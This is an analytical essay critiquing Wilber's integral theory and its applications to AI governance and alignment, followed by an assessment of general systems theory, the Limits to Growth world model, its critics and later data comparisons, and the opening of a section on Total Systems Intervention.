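Mark Edwards, who trained in developmental psychology and organisation theory, has both defended Wilber's method and found serious fault with it. In *Meyerhoff, Wilber and the Post-formal Stages*, he argues that Meyerhoff mistakes the method's purpose. An orienting generalization is a theorist's proposal about how several theories connect, not the lowest common denominator of a field, and social scientists routinely make such proposals. In 1979, for example, Burrell and Morgan sorted theories of organisation by their basic assumptions into a model with four quadrants, with one axis running from subjective to objective. Wilber did not know their work, so Edwards counts it as independent confirmation of part of Wilber's scheme. The confirmation is weak, because crossing any two distinctions produces four boxes, and the contrast between subjective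 and objective is among the most familiar in philosophy.

Edwards also defends Wilber's claim that researchers on "postformal" reasoning agree that there is a stage beyond formal operations. Formal operations, the ability to reason logically about abstractions, is the last of Jean Piaget's stages of child development. Wilber's theory needs a further stage because the integral way of thinking begins roughly there. Meyerhoff had quoted the psychologist Helena Marchand to show that the matter is in dispute. Edwards points out that Marchand herself says that "the bulk of theorists" in postformal research accept such a stage. Edwards adds that researchers outside that community are not the right people to ask.

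Edwards is right about Marchand, but it is hard to accept his rule that only psychologists who study a stage should be asked whether it exists. Psychologists who doubt a stage have little reason to spend a career on it, so those who study it will nearly always agree that it exists. By the same rule, only researchers who work on loss of control would be asked whether it is a serious danger, and only people who sell bias audits would be asked whether audits help.

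The defence also removes the reason Wilber gave for trusting the generalizations, which was that specialists already accepted them. If they are a theorist's own proposals, they need evidence of their own.

Edwards writes in the 2008 article that orienting generalizations "are the creations of the metatheorist", and that the specialists whose work they cover may never have heard of them. He objects that Wilber did not use a formal research method to produce integral theory. Wilber describes reading hundreds of books a year until a new book forms in his head. He did not define the range of theories he meant to cover, draw a sample of them, state how he would compare them, or test the result. As a result, nobody can tell whether he missed whole literatures, and a critic can dismiss the theory as one man's viewpoint. Edwards finds the same fault in Karl Marx, Anthony Giddens and other builders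 of grand theories. He warns that followers of such a theory tend to treat any attempt to change it as an attack on its author.

As a remedy, Edwards wants theorists to follow explicit phases, from choosing a topic and a sampling procedure to evaluating the finished system. He wants other metatheorists to evaluate it, and does not treat agreement among the specialists as the test. This leaves out the specialists, who are the most likely to notice when a generalization misstates their field.

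### The view from 50,000 feet

Supporters of integral theory can also answer that it is a map for orientation, not a hypothesis, so a demand for proof misses the point. A reader named Gene made a similar argument in a message that Wilber quotes with approval in the second part of *What We Are, That We See* (2006), a series of online posts. In his analogy, mountains look rocky and pointy from an aircraft at 50,000 feet. Someone who lives among them may protest that they have evergreens, streams and cool breezes, and may call the passenger ignorant. Both descriptions are accurate, but the resident has never seen the range from above.

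This is a good answer to specialists who complain only that Wilber leaves out detail, since every map does. But a map can also be wrong, and people who know the ground can find its errors. Wilber claims more than a distant view, saying that he has "crawled" over much of the terrain and that the model works in great detail.

The details of the levels are hypotheses, some of them numerical. Petersen and Jaruzel (2013) checked several in *Argumentum ad Wilberiam*, a paper for a conference on integral theory. Wilber had written that about 2% of adults are at the "second tier", his name for the integral stages, and that the figure rises to 38% after four years of meditation. The closest study they could find gave the period as eleven years, and 9% of its meditators had already scored at the highest stages at the start. A related study had only 34 meditators, all from Maharishi University of Management.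 They moved up by about 0.7 of a stage in a decade, but the university's teaching or their existing interest in personal growth could explain the change. Wilber also describes four stages above the second tier, while the most careful researcher in the area had tentative data for one.

Wilber called the meditation figures "truly staggering research". They could be staggering only if the research might have come out differently, and a claim that research could contradict is a hypothesis.

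### How Wilber ranks critics

Wilber gives the levels colours and groups them into tiers. Petersen and Jaruzel list them as follows, from the lowest to the highest:

| Tier | Stages |
|---|---|
| First | Crimson (archaic), magenta (magic), red (magic-mythic), amber (mythic), amber-orange (mythic-rational), orange (rational), green (pluralistic) |
| Second | Teal (holistic), turquoise (integral) |
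| Third | Indigo, violet, ultraviolet, white |

Roughly, people at amber take a sacred text as the authority, people at orange rely on science, and people at green want equal respect for many perspectives and distrust rankings. According to Wilber, only people at the second tier and above can see how all the perspectives fit together, so the theory can classify people who reject it as being below that tier.

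In the satirical novel *Boomeritis* (2002), Wilber gave the name "boomeritis" to what he thinks goes wrong at green, a mixture of egalitarian ideals and unexamined narcissism that he attributes to the baby-boom generation and its children. The hero, also called Ken Wilber, studies AI at MIT and expects human consciousness to leave the body and merge with machines. He hears lectures about boomeritis at an "Integral Center".

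Four years later Wilber answered his critics online in the first part of *What We Are, That We See* (Wilber, 2006). The post is long, jocular and in places obscene, but it also contains a serious argument. If a fundamentalist tells a scientist that evolution is false because it is not in the Bible, evidence cannot settle the matter, because the two do not accept the same evidence. Wilber concludes that criticism of a higher level from a lower one is "neither true nor false, but empty". He says that many of his own critics are at green or orange and cannot see what they are criticising.

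Wilber has an interpretation for almost any response:

| What the critic does | What Wilber makes of it |
|---|---|
| Finds the post repulsive | Everyone at green will react this way |
| Complains about the idea of boomeritis | Those who complain most nearly always have the worst cases |
| Points out that test data show no boomeritis | The condition is unconscious, so answers to conscious questions cannot reveal it |
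| Does careful research and finds no second tier | Researchers at the first tier cannot register second-tier facts |

Wilber cannot lose an argument on these terms, and neither could the admirers of Marx and Freud whom Popper described.

Wilber says he lives for good criticism, praises Edwards's, and insists that people at the second tier can disagree with him. But his only test for who is at the second tier is his own impression of how many perspectives a person takes into account. Before publishing, he sent a draft to about 200 people, and 30% of the responses opposed posting it. He says nearly all of those readers accepted its main points but objected to its tone.

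Meyerhoff, in *An “Intellectual Tragedy”*, attacks Wilber's comparison with the fundamentalist. Science brought a new way of deciding questions, which the fundamentalist does not use, but Wilber names no new method that people at turquoise have and people at green lack. He makes arguments and cites literature, just as his critics do. Even in Wilber's own example, the fundamentalist's claim is false rather than empty, and fossils disprove it whether or not the fundamentalist accepts them.

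Meyerhoff adds that anyone can rank opponents in this way. Communists could use their theory of history to place integral theorists at a backward stage and send them for re-education. Meyerhoff is partly open to the same criticism, since *Bald Ambition* includes a psychological analysis of Wilber's beliefs, and Edwards complains of its speculation about Wilber's motives. But Meyerhoff also analyses his own beliefs, and says that only arguments and evidence can show a belief to be wrong.

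According to *Integral World*, a website that had published many of the critics, the 2006 post silenced open dialogue for years. Frank Visser, who founded the site and was one of the post's targets, describes the post as the point at which integral theory turned inward.

### What a fair use of stages would measure

Developmental psychology can still be relevant to a dispute. Many young children who watch someone pour water from a wide glass into a tall one say there is now more water. Their stage of development may explain the mistake, but an adult who wants to show them that it is a mistake has to pour the water back.

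Researchers could test the claim that critics at the green stage cannot understand an integral account of AI risk. They would first have to find each participant's stage with a test that mentions neither AI nor integral theory, such as the sentence-completion test that the psychologist Jane Loevinger developed to measure maturity. The scorers should not know what the participants think about AI. Each participant would then write the best case for the account, and people who hold it would judge the essays without knowing who wrote them. Wilber would have little reason to object to this test, since he quotes with approval an old saying that you understand an opponent's ideas only when you can argue them better than the opponent.

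The claim would gain support if participants at turquoise succeeded and participants at green failed, even among people with the same education, verbal ability and knowledge of AI, and it would lose support if both groups did equally well. The study would be expensive because, if Wilber is right that 2% of adults are at the second tier, researchers would have to test about 2,500 randomly chosen people to find 50 at that tier.

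They would also have to measure each person more than once. The Institute of Applied Metatheory's *Beyond Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI that relies heavily on stages, cites research by Walker, Gustafson and Hennig which found that people reason at several stages at once. An angry comment on a website is therefore poor evidence of a person's development.

Petersen and Jaruzel accept that some academic disputes may come from differences in stage. They ask writers who think a dispute does to say so explicitly and to explain why they gave some views less weight. Somebody would still have to answer the objection, because a critic at the green stage who says that a figure has no source may be right.

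### Four quadrants of AI governance

Younas and Zeng, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, apply the theory to AI governance, which for them includes ethics and technical safety. They concede that its legitimacy is open to debate and defend it as useful in practice. They fill the quadrants as follows:

- **Inner individual:** ethics and human values. This covers consent, privacy, autonomy, mental health, fair results and design that respects human dignity.
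- **Outer individual:** technical standards and safety. This covers testing, monitoring, cybersecurity and known problems such as reward hacking. It also includes the more than 100 AI ethics principles in circulation, which one might have expected to find under ethics.
- **Inner collective:** culture and public narratives. Younas and Zeng say, for example, that Japan's positive stories about technology make people there readier to accept robots.
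- **Outer collective:** laws and institutions, such as the European Union's data protection law and AI Act, and the principles of the OECD and UNESCO.

Biased hiring software is a good test of this arrangement. Younas and Zeng deal with prejudice and unjust results under the inner individual, but they also list bias under the outer individual, among the faults that technical testing should prevent. If each problem belongs in only one quadrant, this is a mistake. A follower of Wilber could fairly reply that the quadrants are four ways of looking at one event rather than separate categories. But if every problem appears in all four quadrants, nobody learns anything about a problem from the quadrant it is placed in.

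Younas and Zeng also don't make clear whose inside and outside they mean. Wilber's two individual quadrants describe the experience and behaviour of the same person, but Younas and Zeng mostly put the user's experience in one and the AI system's behaviour in the other.

In the quadrant for shared culture, Younas and Zeng want public dialogue that addresses "misconceptions" and schools that develop a positive mindset. They write about discourses that "instill societal fears" about lost jobs and breaches of privacy. They also say that accounts of surveillance in low-income communities show that designers must understand the social effects of AI, but much of the quadrant is about acceptance. A warehouse worker who expects to lose a job to a machine may be right. Economists could check that prediction, but Younas and Zeng give no way to tell a misconception from a justified fear.

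Younas and Zeng name reward hacking but never discuss loss of control, where people can no longer correct a system or switch it off. One could add it under technical safety, but the remedies there, testing and monitoring, help only if somebody can still act on what the monitoring finds. Younas and Zeng hope that a holistic framework will ensure that no critical aspect goes unnoticed. Four empty quadrants can't ensure that, because they don't point to any risk that the person filling them in hasn't already thought of.

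Younas and Zeng also don't say what to do when quadrants conflict. They hold that all four must develop in coordination and, following Wilber, that none is superior. Suppose an auditor needs to know applicants' race to measure bias, but the applicants want to keep it private. Younas and Zeng support both fairness and privacy. They borrow Wilber's idea of a "pathological hierarchy", in which one part behaves as if it were the whole, but the auditor and the applicants could each accuse the other of that.

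The quadrants do offer a checklist. Besides running the audit that New York's law requires, someone who used them would ask what the recruiter believes about the software, what the recruiter then does, and what the firm considers a good candidate. These questions are useful because participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment mostly passed on the software's bias. An engineer might not ask them without the quadrants, though a sociotechnical researcher would.

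Younas and Zeng also propose using the theory to find gaps in literature reviews, though they do not carry out such a review with a defined set of papers. Suppose a reviewer sorted 100 papers on hiring software and found that 60 dealt with the program's behaviour, 30 with law, 8 with applicants' experience and 2 with shared ideas of merit. The reviewer would then have a reason to look for more work on merit, although the low count might also mean that the reviewer had searched only computer science journals. Before counting, the reviewer would need a rule for classifying papers on bias, which could fit more than one category.

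### Opinions on AI by colour

In 2023 Integral Life, an organisation that publishes work based on Wilber's theory, began a series of conversations about AI. The hosts, Corey deVos and Bruce Alderman, started with what people were saying about AI on YouTube, which deVos sorted by colour. He described talk of a "singularity rapture" or human extinction as ungrounded amber mythology. He placed advice on surviving and thriving in the transition at roughly orange, and analysis using systems theory and game theory at late green or perhaps early teal. The series itself, he said, would be "aspirationally turquoise". He then said that all these perspectives were valid and even valuable.

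It is unclear what "valid" means here. AI cannot both bring about a rapture and wipe out humanity, so at most one of those forecasts is right. If deVos meant only that each view deserves a hearing, he still used the colours to tell the audience which ones to take less seriously. The same claim can also get a different colour depending on who makes it. Some people argue from game theory that AI could cause extinction, since competing developers cut back on safety when each fears falling behind. deVos might have called that version teal. The colour then describes how someone talks about extinction and doesn't help the audience judge how likely it is.

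deVos judged the speakers by impression. His guest Robb Smith mentioned that their colleagues had repeatedly tested AI systems to track their development, but nobody reported a test of the people whose views deVos was sorting.

Smith also mapped AI's effects in the four quadrants and included some forecasts. He suspected that people would have private AI assistants within about two years. He also predicted that innovation would flatten and established companies would keep their power, because they could immediately copy any newcomer's idea. To Smith's credit, events could prove these forecasts wrong. But he also said that other people could use the same tool to draw a different map. Someone who expected cheap AI to help newcomers overthrow the established companies would have put that forecast in the same quadrant. The forecasts come from Smith's views about business and technology, so their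 success or failure would be little evidence for or against integral theory.

### Recent integral and critical-realist writing on AI

*Beyond Alignment*, an internal working draft from Integral Life's sister organisation, the Institute of Applied Metatheory, goes further into technical AI research. It combines Wilber's ideas with critical realism, Roy Bhaskar's philosophy that the world has real structures whether or not anyone knows about them. The paper argues that alignment researchers try to make AI conform to "human values" as if these were a single target, when moral reasoning develops in stages and people at different stages disagree even about what a moral question is. On this view, developers who train a model on human raters' preferences build in the raters' stage, and hiring more raters from the same stage does not help. Averaging across stages produces a position that nobody holds.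 The paper proposes that AI should instead learn to navigate the whole landscape of values.

The point about averages is good, and the claim about raters is even better because researchers could test it. They could measure the raters' stages and check whether these predict the ratings after controlling for education, age and politics. The paper cites evidence that this kind of training represents diverse values poorly, but that evidence alone does not point to stages as the cause, because raters who shared a country or an employer could produce the same result.

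The paper is less open to refutation on its central thesis, that some values are really deeper than others. It argues that anyone who disputes this must distinguish better arguments from worse ones, and so already assumes what they deny. But a sceptic can think that some arguments are better than others without accepting the paper's further claim that natural and human history tends towards integration. The paper's reply is fairer than Wilber's in 2006 because it addresses what the objector says rather than the objector's stage of development, but it still treats an objection as support for the thesis.

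The paper's two main sources, Bhaskar's critical realism and Wilber's integral theory, also don't fit together easily. Bhaskar called it the "epistemic fallacy" to reduce questions about what exists to questions about what people can know. *Beyond Alignment* finds a version of this mistake in alignment research. In *On integral theory*, Nunez (2023), a critical realist, accuses integral theory of committing it deliberately, because Wilber refuses to treat the world as prior to people's perspectives on it. The paper presents its source traditions as converging and correcting one another's limitations, but if Nunez is right, one of these two would have to give up something basic before they could converge.

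Visser writes about AI from outside Wilber's camp, often with the help of chatbots. *The Rise of AI*, which he produced with ChatGPT, sorts reactions to AI into six groups: enthusiasts, pragmatists, existential alarmists, cultural sceptics, spiritual sceptics and "mystical reframers", who see AI as part of Spirit's unfolding. It groups people by what they argue rather than how developed they are, so someone in any group can answer back, but it is still only a taxonomy. Two of the groups overlap, as the text admits, and "alarmist" is not a neutral name for people who doubt that anyone can solve the alignment problem. The text also remarks that AI-generated discussions of integral theory can be more balanced than human ones, which is weak evidence because the remark comes from a chatbot's output.

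In May 2026 a YouTube channel posted a conversation of about 45 minutes between Wilber and an AI system called Cassian. Visser reviewed the conversation with Grok and ChatGPT in *Ken Wilber's Conversation with AI*. Integral Life offers its readers a "True-But-Partial Integrator", which its *Integral Thinking Meets AI* describes as an AI tool for finding the truth in any perspective and identifying what is missing from it. If the tool always found some truth in a view, it could never report that a view is just wrong.

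The ranking of critics has carried over to AI. An essay on Integral World presents a union of human and artificial minds as the ultimate resolution of "Tier 1 conflicts". A Grok-generated summary of the essay says that its afterword answers materialist critics, and describes Visser's interpretation of integral theory as "Orange-leaning". *The Rise of AI* gives the objection from Visser's site that such visions are metaphysical projections rather than conclusions from evidence, and calling this objection orange does not provide evidence for them.

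## General systems theory and the Limits to Growth model

General systems theory was a mid-twentieth-century movement whose members looked for laws that take the same form in different sciences. Like Wilber, they wanted one framework for all knowledge, but they hoped to find it in mathematics rather than in stages of consciousness. They made few testable claims. But in the early 1970s, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used related ideas to build a computer model of the world's population and economy. The model produced numbers and dates, which people have argued over for more than fifty years.

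### Laws of the same form

The Austrian biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy gave general systems theory its name. He noticed that scientists in separate fields kept arriving at the same equations. For example, a colony of bacteria with plenty of food grows in proportion to its size, and so does a sum of money at compound interest. Bertalanffy hoped to state such laws once, for anything made of interacting parts, so that each science would not have to rediscover them.

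The economist Kenneth Boulding took up the idea because he thought specialists were losing the ability to talk to one another. In *General Systems Theory* (Boulding, 1956), he wanted to give them "generalized ears". For instance, an economist who saw that utility theory resembles field theory in physics would be better placed to learn from physicists.

Boulding did not want a theory of practically everything, because "we always pay for generality by sacrificing content". He thought every purpose has an "optimum degree of generality", somewhere between the specific that has no meaning and the general that has no content, and that the separate sciences do not always reach it. He gave no rule for finding it, but one of his examples suggests what he had in mind. People, animals and commercial goods all form populations, with additions and losses. If a firm has 1,000 vans, scraps a tenth of them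 each year and buys 80, it will have 980 next year. The same calculation works for a herd of deer. The statement that everything interacts with its environment is more general, but nobody can calculate anything from it.

At its most modest, the theory was to point out similarities between fields and supply models that work in at least two of them. Boulding also had a more ambitious plan, with less confidence in it, for a "system of systems" that would order theories by the complexity of what they describe:

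| Level | What belongs there |
|---|---|
| 1. Frameworks | Static structures, such as the arrangement of atoms in a crystal |
| 2. Clockworks | Things with predetermined motions, such as the solar system |
| 3. Thermostats | Things that correct their own departures from a set value |
| 4. Cells | Structures that maintain themselves while material passes through them |
| 5. Plants | Societies of cells with a division of labour |
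| 6. Animals | Creatures that act on an inner picture of their surroundings |
| 7. Human beings | Creatures with language and self-consciousness |
| 8. Social organisations | Roles joined by channels of communication |
| 9. Transcendental systems | Ultimates, absolutes and "inescapable unknowables" |

Boulding judged that adequate theories existed only up to about the fourth level. Economists were using level-two models to study a level-eight subject, and he warned them not to mistake a useful first approximation for the final account.

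Boulding hoped that the gaps in his scheme would guide research as the gaps in the periodic table had guided chemists. Chemists could use the table to predict roughly how heavy a missing element would be and how it would react, so they could recognise it when they found it. Boulding's levels, however, show only that a theory of plants or of societies is missing. He did make one guess, calling it "almost inconceivable" that people would make a machine that could write a poem. Language models now write poems, and their makers built them without needing a finished theory of level seven.

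### "So what?"

Boulding admitted that the demand for general systems theory was clearer than the supply. In a 1956 essay on a similar theory of behaviour, the philosopher R. C. Buck complained that when somebody points out that two very different things share a pattern, one is tempted to reply "so what?" He also could not think of anything that would fail to count as a system.

A good answer to Buck would be a case in which knowledge moved from one field to another, and physics has some. In the 1840s William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used the mathematics of heat flow to solve problems about electric charge. He did so without a general theory of systems, which did not exist for another century. Bertalanffy distinguished loose analogies from what he called homologies, where the causes differ but the laws have the same form. One of his examples was heat flow, which obeys the equations for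 a fluid although heat is not one. Shared equations can save a scientist a lot of work, but they do not show that two things happen for the same reason.

Later critics had other targets. The sociologist Ida Hoos, in *Systems Analysis in Public Policy* (1972), examined what happened when governments hired aerospace engineers to deal with crime, welfare and waste. Hoos argued that social problems, unlike missiles, have no agreed purpose or parts that engineers can test, so the analysts counted what was easy to count. David Berlinski's *On Systems Analysis* (1976) attacked the mathematics, much of which he considered decoration on claims that did not need it or could not support it. In *The Rise of Systems Theory* (1978), the sociologist Robert Lilienfeld treated the movement as an ideology for experts who wanted to manage society. That may explain the theory's appeal, but it does not show that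 the theory is false.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi once dismissed the movement in similar terms. In an online notebook, *General Systems Theory* (1997), he asks why the phrase is so much more respectable than "theory of things in general". He credits the early volumes of the movement's yearbook with many interesting articles but "nothing remotely resembling a general theory of systems". In December 2024 he added that he should have distinguished four kinds of work:

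- control engineering and signal processing
- the construction of large information systems for bodies such as NASA and the Pentagon
- attempts by people with this training to solve social problems
- the woolly philosophising he had been complaining about

Hoos's criticism applies to the third of these and Buck's to the fourth. Neither is a reason to distrust control engineering. The system safety analysis that some researchers now apply to AI also comes from that engineering tradition.

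Shalizi has also changed his mind about Berlinski's book. He still finds some of its attacks fully deserved, but now thinks others are unfair or based on misunderstandings of their targets, and he would not give the book to a student without rereading it first. He is uneasy partly because Berlinski later became an advocate of intelligent design. That is a good reason to check Berlinski's arguments, but we can't tell from it which of them are wrong.

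### Stocks, flows and feedback

Jay Forrester, an engineer at MIT, developed a method called system dynamics to study companies. He attributed waves of hiring and layoffs to managers' habit of responding too late or too strongly to changes in sales (*American Scientist*, 2012). In 1970 he attended a meeting of the Club of Rome, an informal international group concerned with the world's combined problems, and on the flight home he sketched a model of the world. He published a version in *World Dynamics* (1971). His former student Dennis Meadows then led a team that built a larger model, World3. *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) presented World3 to the public and sold about ten million copies.

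The method has three basic ingredients. A stock is a quantity that builds up or runs down, such as the world's factories and machines. Flows are the yearly additions to a stock and losses from it. Feedback occurs when a stock affects its own flows. For example, more machines produce more goods, some of which are new machines. If investment adds 7% to the stock of machines each year and wear removes 5%, the stock grows by 2% a year and doubles in about 35 years. If investment drops to 4%, the stock shrinks by 1% a year.

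The "standard run" of World3 assumes no great change in people's values or in how the economy works. As resources run down, companies have to put more and more capital into extracting ore and fuel from poorer deposits, so they have less to invest elsewhere. Eventually investment no longer replaces the capital that wears out, and industry shrinks. Farming, which by then depends on fertiliser and fuel, shrinks with it. Population keeps rising for a while because it responds to these changes only after a delay, then falls as food and medical care run short. Meadows and colleagues call this pattern "overshoot and collapse".

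The Limits to Growth modelers had to estimate about a hundred causal links, some with hardly any data. Nobody knew, for example, how global pollution affects human lifespan. They tried several curves and found that the choice did not substantially change the overall pattern. They settled on one in which ten times the pollution level at the time would have almost no effect on lifespan and a hundred times would greatly shorten it.

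### How long a resource lasts

Part of the argument needs no computer. Suppose that a resource would last *s* years at today's rate of use, but that use grows at a rate *r*. After *T* years, people will have used up (e^(*rT*) − 1) / *r* years' worth at today's rate. Setting this equal to *s* gives the formula that Meadows and colleagues used:

*T* = ln(*rs* + 1) / *r*

With *s* = 250 and *r* = 0.02, *T* is ln(6) / 0.02, or about 90 years. The formula gives the following results for other cases:

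| Stock, in years of present use | Yearly growth in use | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | none | 250 years |
| 250 | 2% | 90 years |
| 500 | 2% | 120 years |
| 250 | 1% | 125 years |

Doubling the stock through a new discovery therefore adds only 30 years. Halving the growth rate adds slightly more, and if gains in efficiency offset the growth completely, the original stock lasts 250 years again. If efficiency improves slightly faster, so that use falls by 0.4% a year, the stock never runs out, because all future use adds up to no more than 250 years' worth at the initial rate. The stock could last anywhere from 90 years to forever, depending on how fast efficiency improves relative to demand, which the formula does not predict.

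Meadows and colleagues applied the formula to nineteen resources. Known reserves of chromium would last 420 years at the 1970 rate of use, 95 years if use grew by 2.6% a year, and 154 years with the same growth and five times the reserves. With growing use, gold would last 9 years, or 29 with five times the reserves, which would have taken it to 1999, but mining companies still produce it. The arithmetic was right, but known reserves are a poor measure of what is in the ground, since companies look for more ore when they expect to need it.

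The book also describes a more realistic calculation for a resource like chromium, in which scarcity raises the price and users turn to other metals. Use of the resource then follows a bell-shaped curve and ends after 125 years, or 145 if the reserves double.

### The attack on the world models

The longest reply came from the Science Policy Research Unit at the University of Sussex, where thirteen authors published a critique in 1973, known outside Britain as *Models of Doom*. *Modelling innovation as toxic (techno-economic) positivity* (MacNeil, 2025) traces the dispute in detail. The Sussex group's two main complaints were that the model had too little data behind it and that it left out people's ability to adapt. On the links between pollution, farming and industry, two members of the group wrote that without firm evidence "any relationship assumed in the model must be arbitrary". The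 group also found that adding continuous technical progress throughout the model postponed the collapse indefinitely.

Meadows and colleagues answered that the critics were demanding a perfect model when governments had to act on the best one available. They added that a model that assumes exponential progress will unsurprisingly produce exponential growth. They regarded technology as costly, delayed and dependent on social choices, so they let users switch on recycling or pollution control at a chosen date instead of assuming these would appear when needed.

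MacNeil sides mostly with the MIT team and accuses the Sussex group of a double standard for insisting on precise data about pollution while taking technical progress on faith. The criticism has some merit, but technology had in fact progressed in the past, and anyone who models slower progress needs to explain why it would slow. Neither side could settle the matter by running the model, because the results depended on the rate of progress each side assumed.

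The economist William Nordhaus objected to Forrester's version in the article *Measurement without Data* (1973). Forrester had built the model from plausible relationships without estimating them from observations, and Nordhaus thought the result was "a spurious and misleading precision". Forrester and two colleagues published a long response the following year.

Nordhaus returned to the subject when the MIT authors brought out an updated book, *Beyond the Limits*, in 1992. Nordhaus (1992), in *Lethal Model 2*, sets out a much simpler model that makes the main point of disagreement visible. Output depends on labour, natural resources, land and capital, with shares of 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, and on the level of technology. Land is fixed, capital keeps pace with output, and people use up a constant fraction of the remaining resources each year. Let technology raise output by *h* per cent a year,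 population grow by *n* per cent, and resource use shrink by *m* per cent as the stock runs down. It follows that output per person keeps growing as long as

*h* > 0.2*n* + 0.1*m*

If *n* and *m* are both 1, technical progress of just over 0.3% a year is enough to overcome the limits. But this holds only if the shares stay constant, which means that people can keep replacing scarce inputs with plentiful ones. Nordhaus notes that if replacement is harder, the share of the scarcest input rises towards one. The weight on resources would then be far more than 0.1, and the required rate of progress would rise. The dispute therefore depends on how easily people can find substitutes and how fast technology improves, both of which economists can try to measure. The simple version also leaves out pollution. Nordhaus concedes that markets do not deal with pollution automatically, and calls it reckless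 to dismiss ecological worries without considering them.

Critics could argue at this level of detail because the MIT authors had committed themselves to specific equations and figures. Nordhaus worked out the equations of the 1992 version from a computer program they had supplied, and counted seven changes in twenty years. He also checked their description of a sustainable world, in which industrial output of $350 per person would provide roughly the material comforts of Europe. South Korea, their example of a country already at that level, had an income per person of $7,190. Dennis Meadows explained that the $350 referred to consumer goods in 1968 dollars. Nordhaus calculated that it was then too low by a factor of 11 rather than 58.

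Bertalanffy and Boulding's general theory contained no such figures, so no one could have caught them in an error of this kind. In an interview in Oltmans (1973), *Seicho no genkai o meguru sekai chishikijin 71-nin no shogen*, a Japanese collection of conversations about the book, Nordhaus credits the MIT team with making explicit and quantitative what most people had held only as an impression. He thought this concreteness shocked the public and enraged economists.

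### Scenarios or forecasts

The MIT authors have always said that their graphs are not exact predictions. In 1972 they compared the model to someone who throws a ball into the air and knows it will rise and then fall, but not how high it will go. They left the vertical scales off their graphs for the same reason.

This is a fair answer to critics who treat one curve as a prophecy, such as those who have claimed that the book predicted the exhaustion of resources by 1990. But a scenario is also a conditional forecast, which is wrong if the condition holds and the outcome does not follow. The comparison with the ball is itself a bold claim, since it rules out indefinite growth. Meadows and colleagues stated in 1972 that growth followed by collapse was the system's basic behaviour under all the assumptions they had tested so far. They also made a forecast that can be checked in 2072: if demand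 kept growing exponentially, most important minerals would be extremely costly within 100 years, whatever people discovered or invented.

In the published scenarios, the model avoids collapse only when people deliberately stop the growth of population and industry. *The Limits to Growth and Cold War Political Economy* (2026) argues that the design of the scenarios ranks the possible paths of development, since every path based on growth, capitalist or socialist, ends in collapse. That ranking follows almost automatically from the model's fixed limits and its assumptions about technology, so it applies to the real world only to the extent that those assumptions are true.

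### Fifty years of data

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) projected a world population of 7 billion by 2002. MacNeil puts the actual number at about 6.27 billion, so the projection was 12% too high, although a Sussex author had expected it to be too low.

Turner (2008) made the first systematic comparison, using three of the original scenarios and thirty years of data. The standard run fitted best. Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, repeated the comparison with a 2004 version of the model, four scenarios and ten variables, including population, food, industrial output and pollution. For each variable, Herrington compared the model's latest value and recent rate of change with the recorded ones, and calculated the average error over the whole period. A scenario counted as a fit if it came within 20% on value, 50% on rate of change and 20% on average error. Ties counted for every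 scenario involved.

| Scenario | Outcome in the model | Variables for which it fitted best |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Collapse from lack of resources | 4 |
| The same with twice the resources | Collapse from pollution | 6 |
| Very rapid technical progress | Decline without collapse | 7 |
| Technical progress and a deliberate end to growth | Stable population and welfare | 3 |

No scenario fitted the other two variables.

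The two leading scenarios both show growth coming to a halt within about a decade of the study. The evidence falls well short of confirming a prediction of collapse, though newspapers could easily report it that way. Herrington notes that the two scenarios hardly differ before 2020, so data from before then cannot be used to distinguish a collapse from a soft landing. Many series would also fit a model in which growth carries on, but the study did not include one, so it lacks the comparison with a rival that Popper asked for.

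Food is the exception. Judging from Herrington's figures, food per person was already falling in all four scenarios at the end of the period, while the recorded supply of calories was still rising. The model's values were 10% to 15% too low. According to Nordhaus, food per person in the 1992 version peaks in 1994 and then falls by 40% over three decades, which did not happen. Herrington writes that the reversals in all the books' graphs come after 2000, which is hard to reconcile with Nordhaus's reading. Hunger is one of the main ways collapse affects the population in World3, so the error on food matters more than a good fit for population, which changes slowly and is easy to extrapolate.

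Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, tried to improve the fit by adjusting 35 of the model's parameters. They varied the parameters one at a time, kept whichever value brought the model closest to eight data series, and repeated the process until the error stopped falling. This reduced the total error by 18%, from 0.332 to 0.272. The recalibrated model still collapses between 2024 and 2030, and the cause is again a lack of resources.

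Some of the new parameters are hard to believe. The average life of industrial capital rises from 2 years to 15, which is reasonable, but the share of working-age people in the labour force rises from 75% to 102%. The delay before pollution takes effect grows from 20 years to 116, which largely explains why pollution no longer causes the collapse. The fit for human welfare became worse. With so many parameters to adjust, a closer match to the past is weak evidence about the future. A more convincing test would be to set the parameters using data up to 2000 and check how well the model reproduced the next twenty years.

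Nebel and colleagues also note that resources and pollution, the two possible causes of collapse, are the sectors with the poorest data, and they warn against relying on the date of the peak. They think the model's equations hold only while growth continues, because people would reorganise the economy in a crisis. If they are right, the downward half of the curves, which made the book famous, contains little information.

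The newest recalculation, Warm (2026), *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?*, is a guest post on a blog and so far only one person's estimate. *Limits to Growth Update* summarises the result as a later and more gradual decline than in the original. Nebel and colleagues also found that most peaks moved a few years later. A shift of a few years is minor in a model that covers two centuries, and new data should change the parameters. But the world model will fit Lakatos's description of a degenerating programme if industrial output is still growing after 2030 and the next recalibration moves the peak again without predicting anything that a model of continued growth would not.

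## Total Systems Intervention and the problem of incompatible methods

Total Systems Intervention is a procedure for choosing among methods of solving problems in organisations, including methods whose inventors disagreed about what a system is. Robert Flood and Michael Jackson, two systems researchers in Britain, published it in 1991 to end a long quarrel in their field. They defended it with complementarism, the claim that methods with conflicting assumptions can be combined by using each for a different purpose. Their critics found faults that reappear in recent work on AI.

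### Hard and soft methods

The researchers who built World3 treated the world as a system that exists whether or not anyone models it, and tried to represent it well enough to work out what would happen. Systems analysts and engineers did the same on a smaller scale for companies and governments. These "hard" methods suit a client who knows what the problem is. If a hospital wants shorter waits in its emergency department, an analyst can count arrivals, time treatments and calculate how many doctors it needs on a Saturday night.

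From the late 1960s, C. West Churchman, Russell Ackoff, Peter Checkland and others objected that people often disagree about what the problem is. The hospital's managers may want to meet a target, while its nurses think that too many patients come because they cannot see a family doctor. "Soft" methods help people explore these differences, using models only to aid discussion. Midgley and Rajagopalan's *Critical Systems Thinking, Systemic Intervention and Beyond* gives a practical reason for the move to soft methods: people often resisted experts' recommendations when they had no part in making them. But soft methods work only if people speak freely, and a nurse who fears dismissal may stay quiet.

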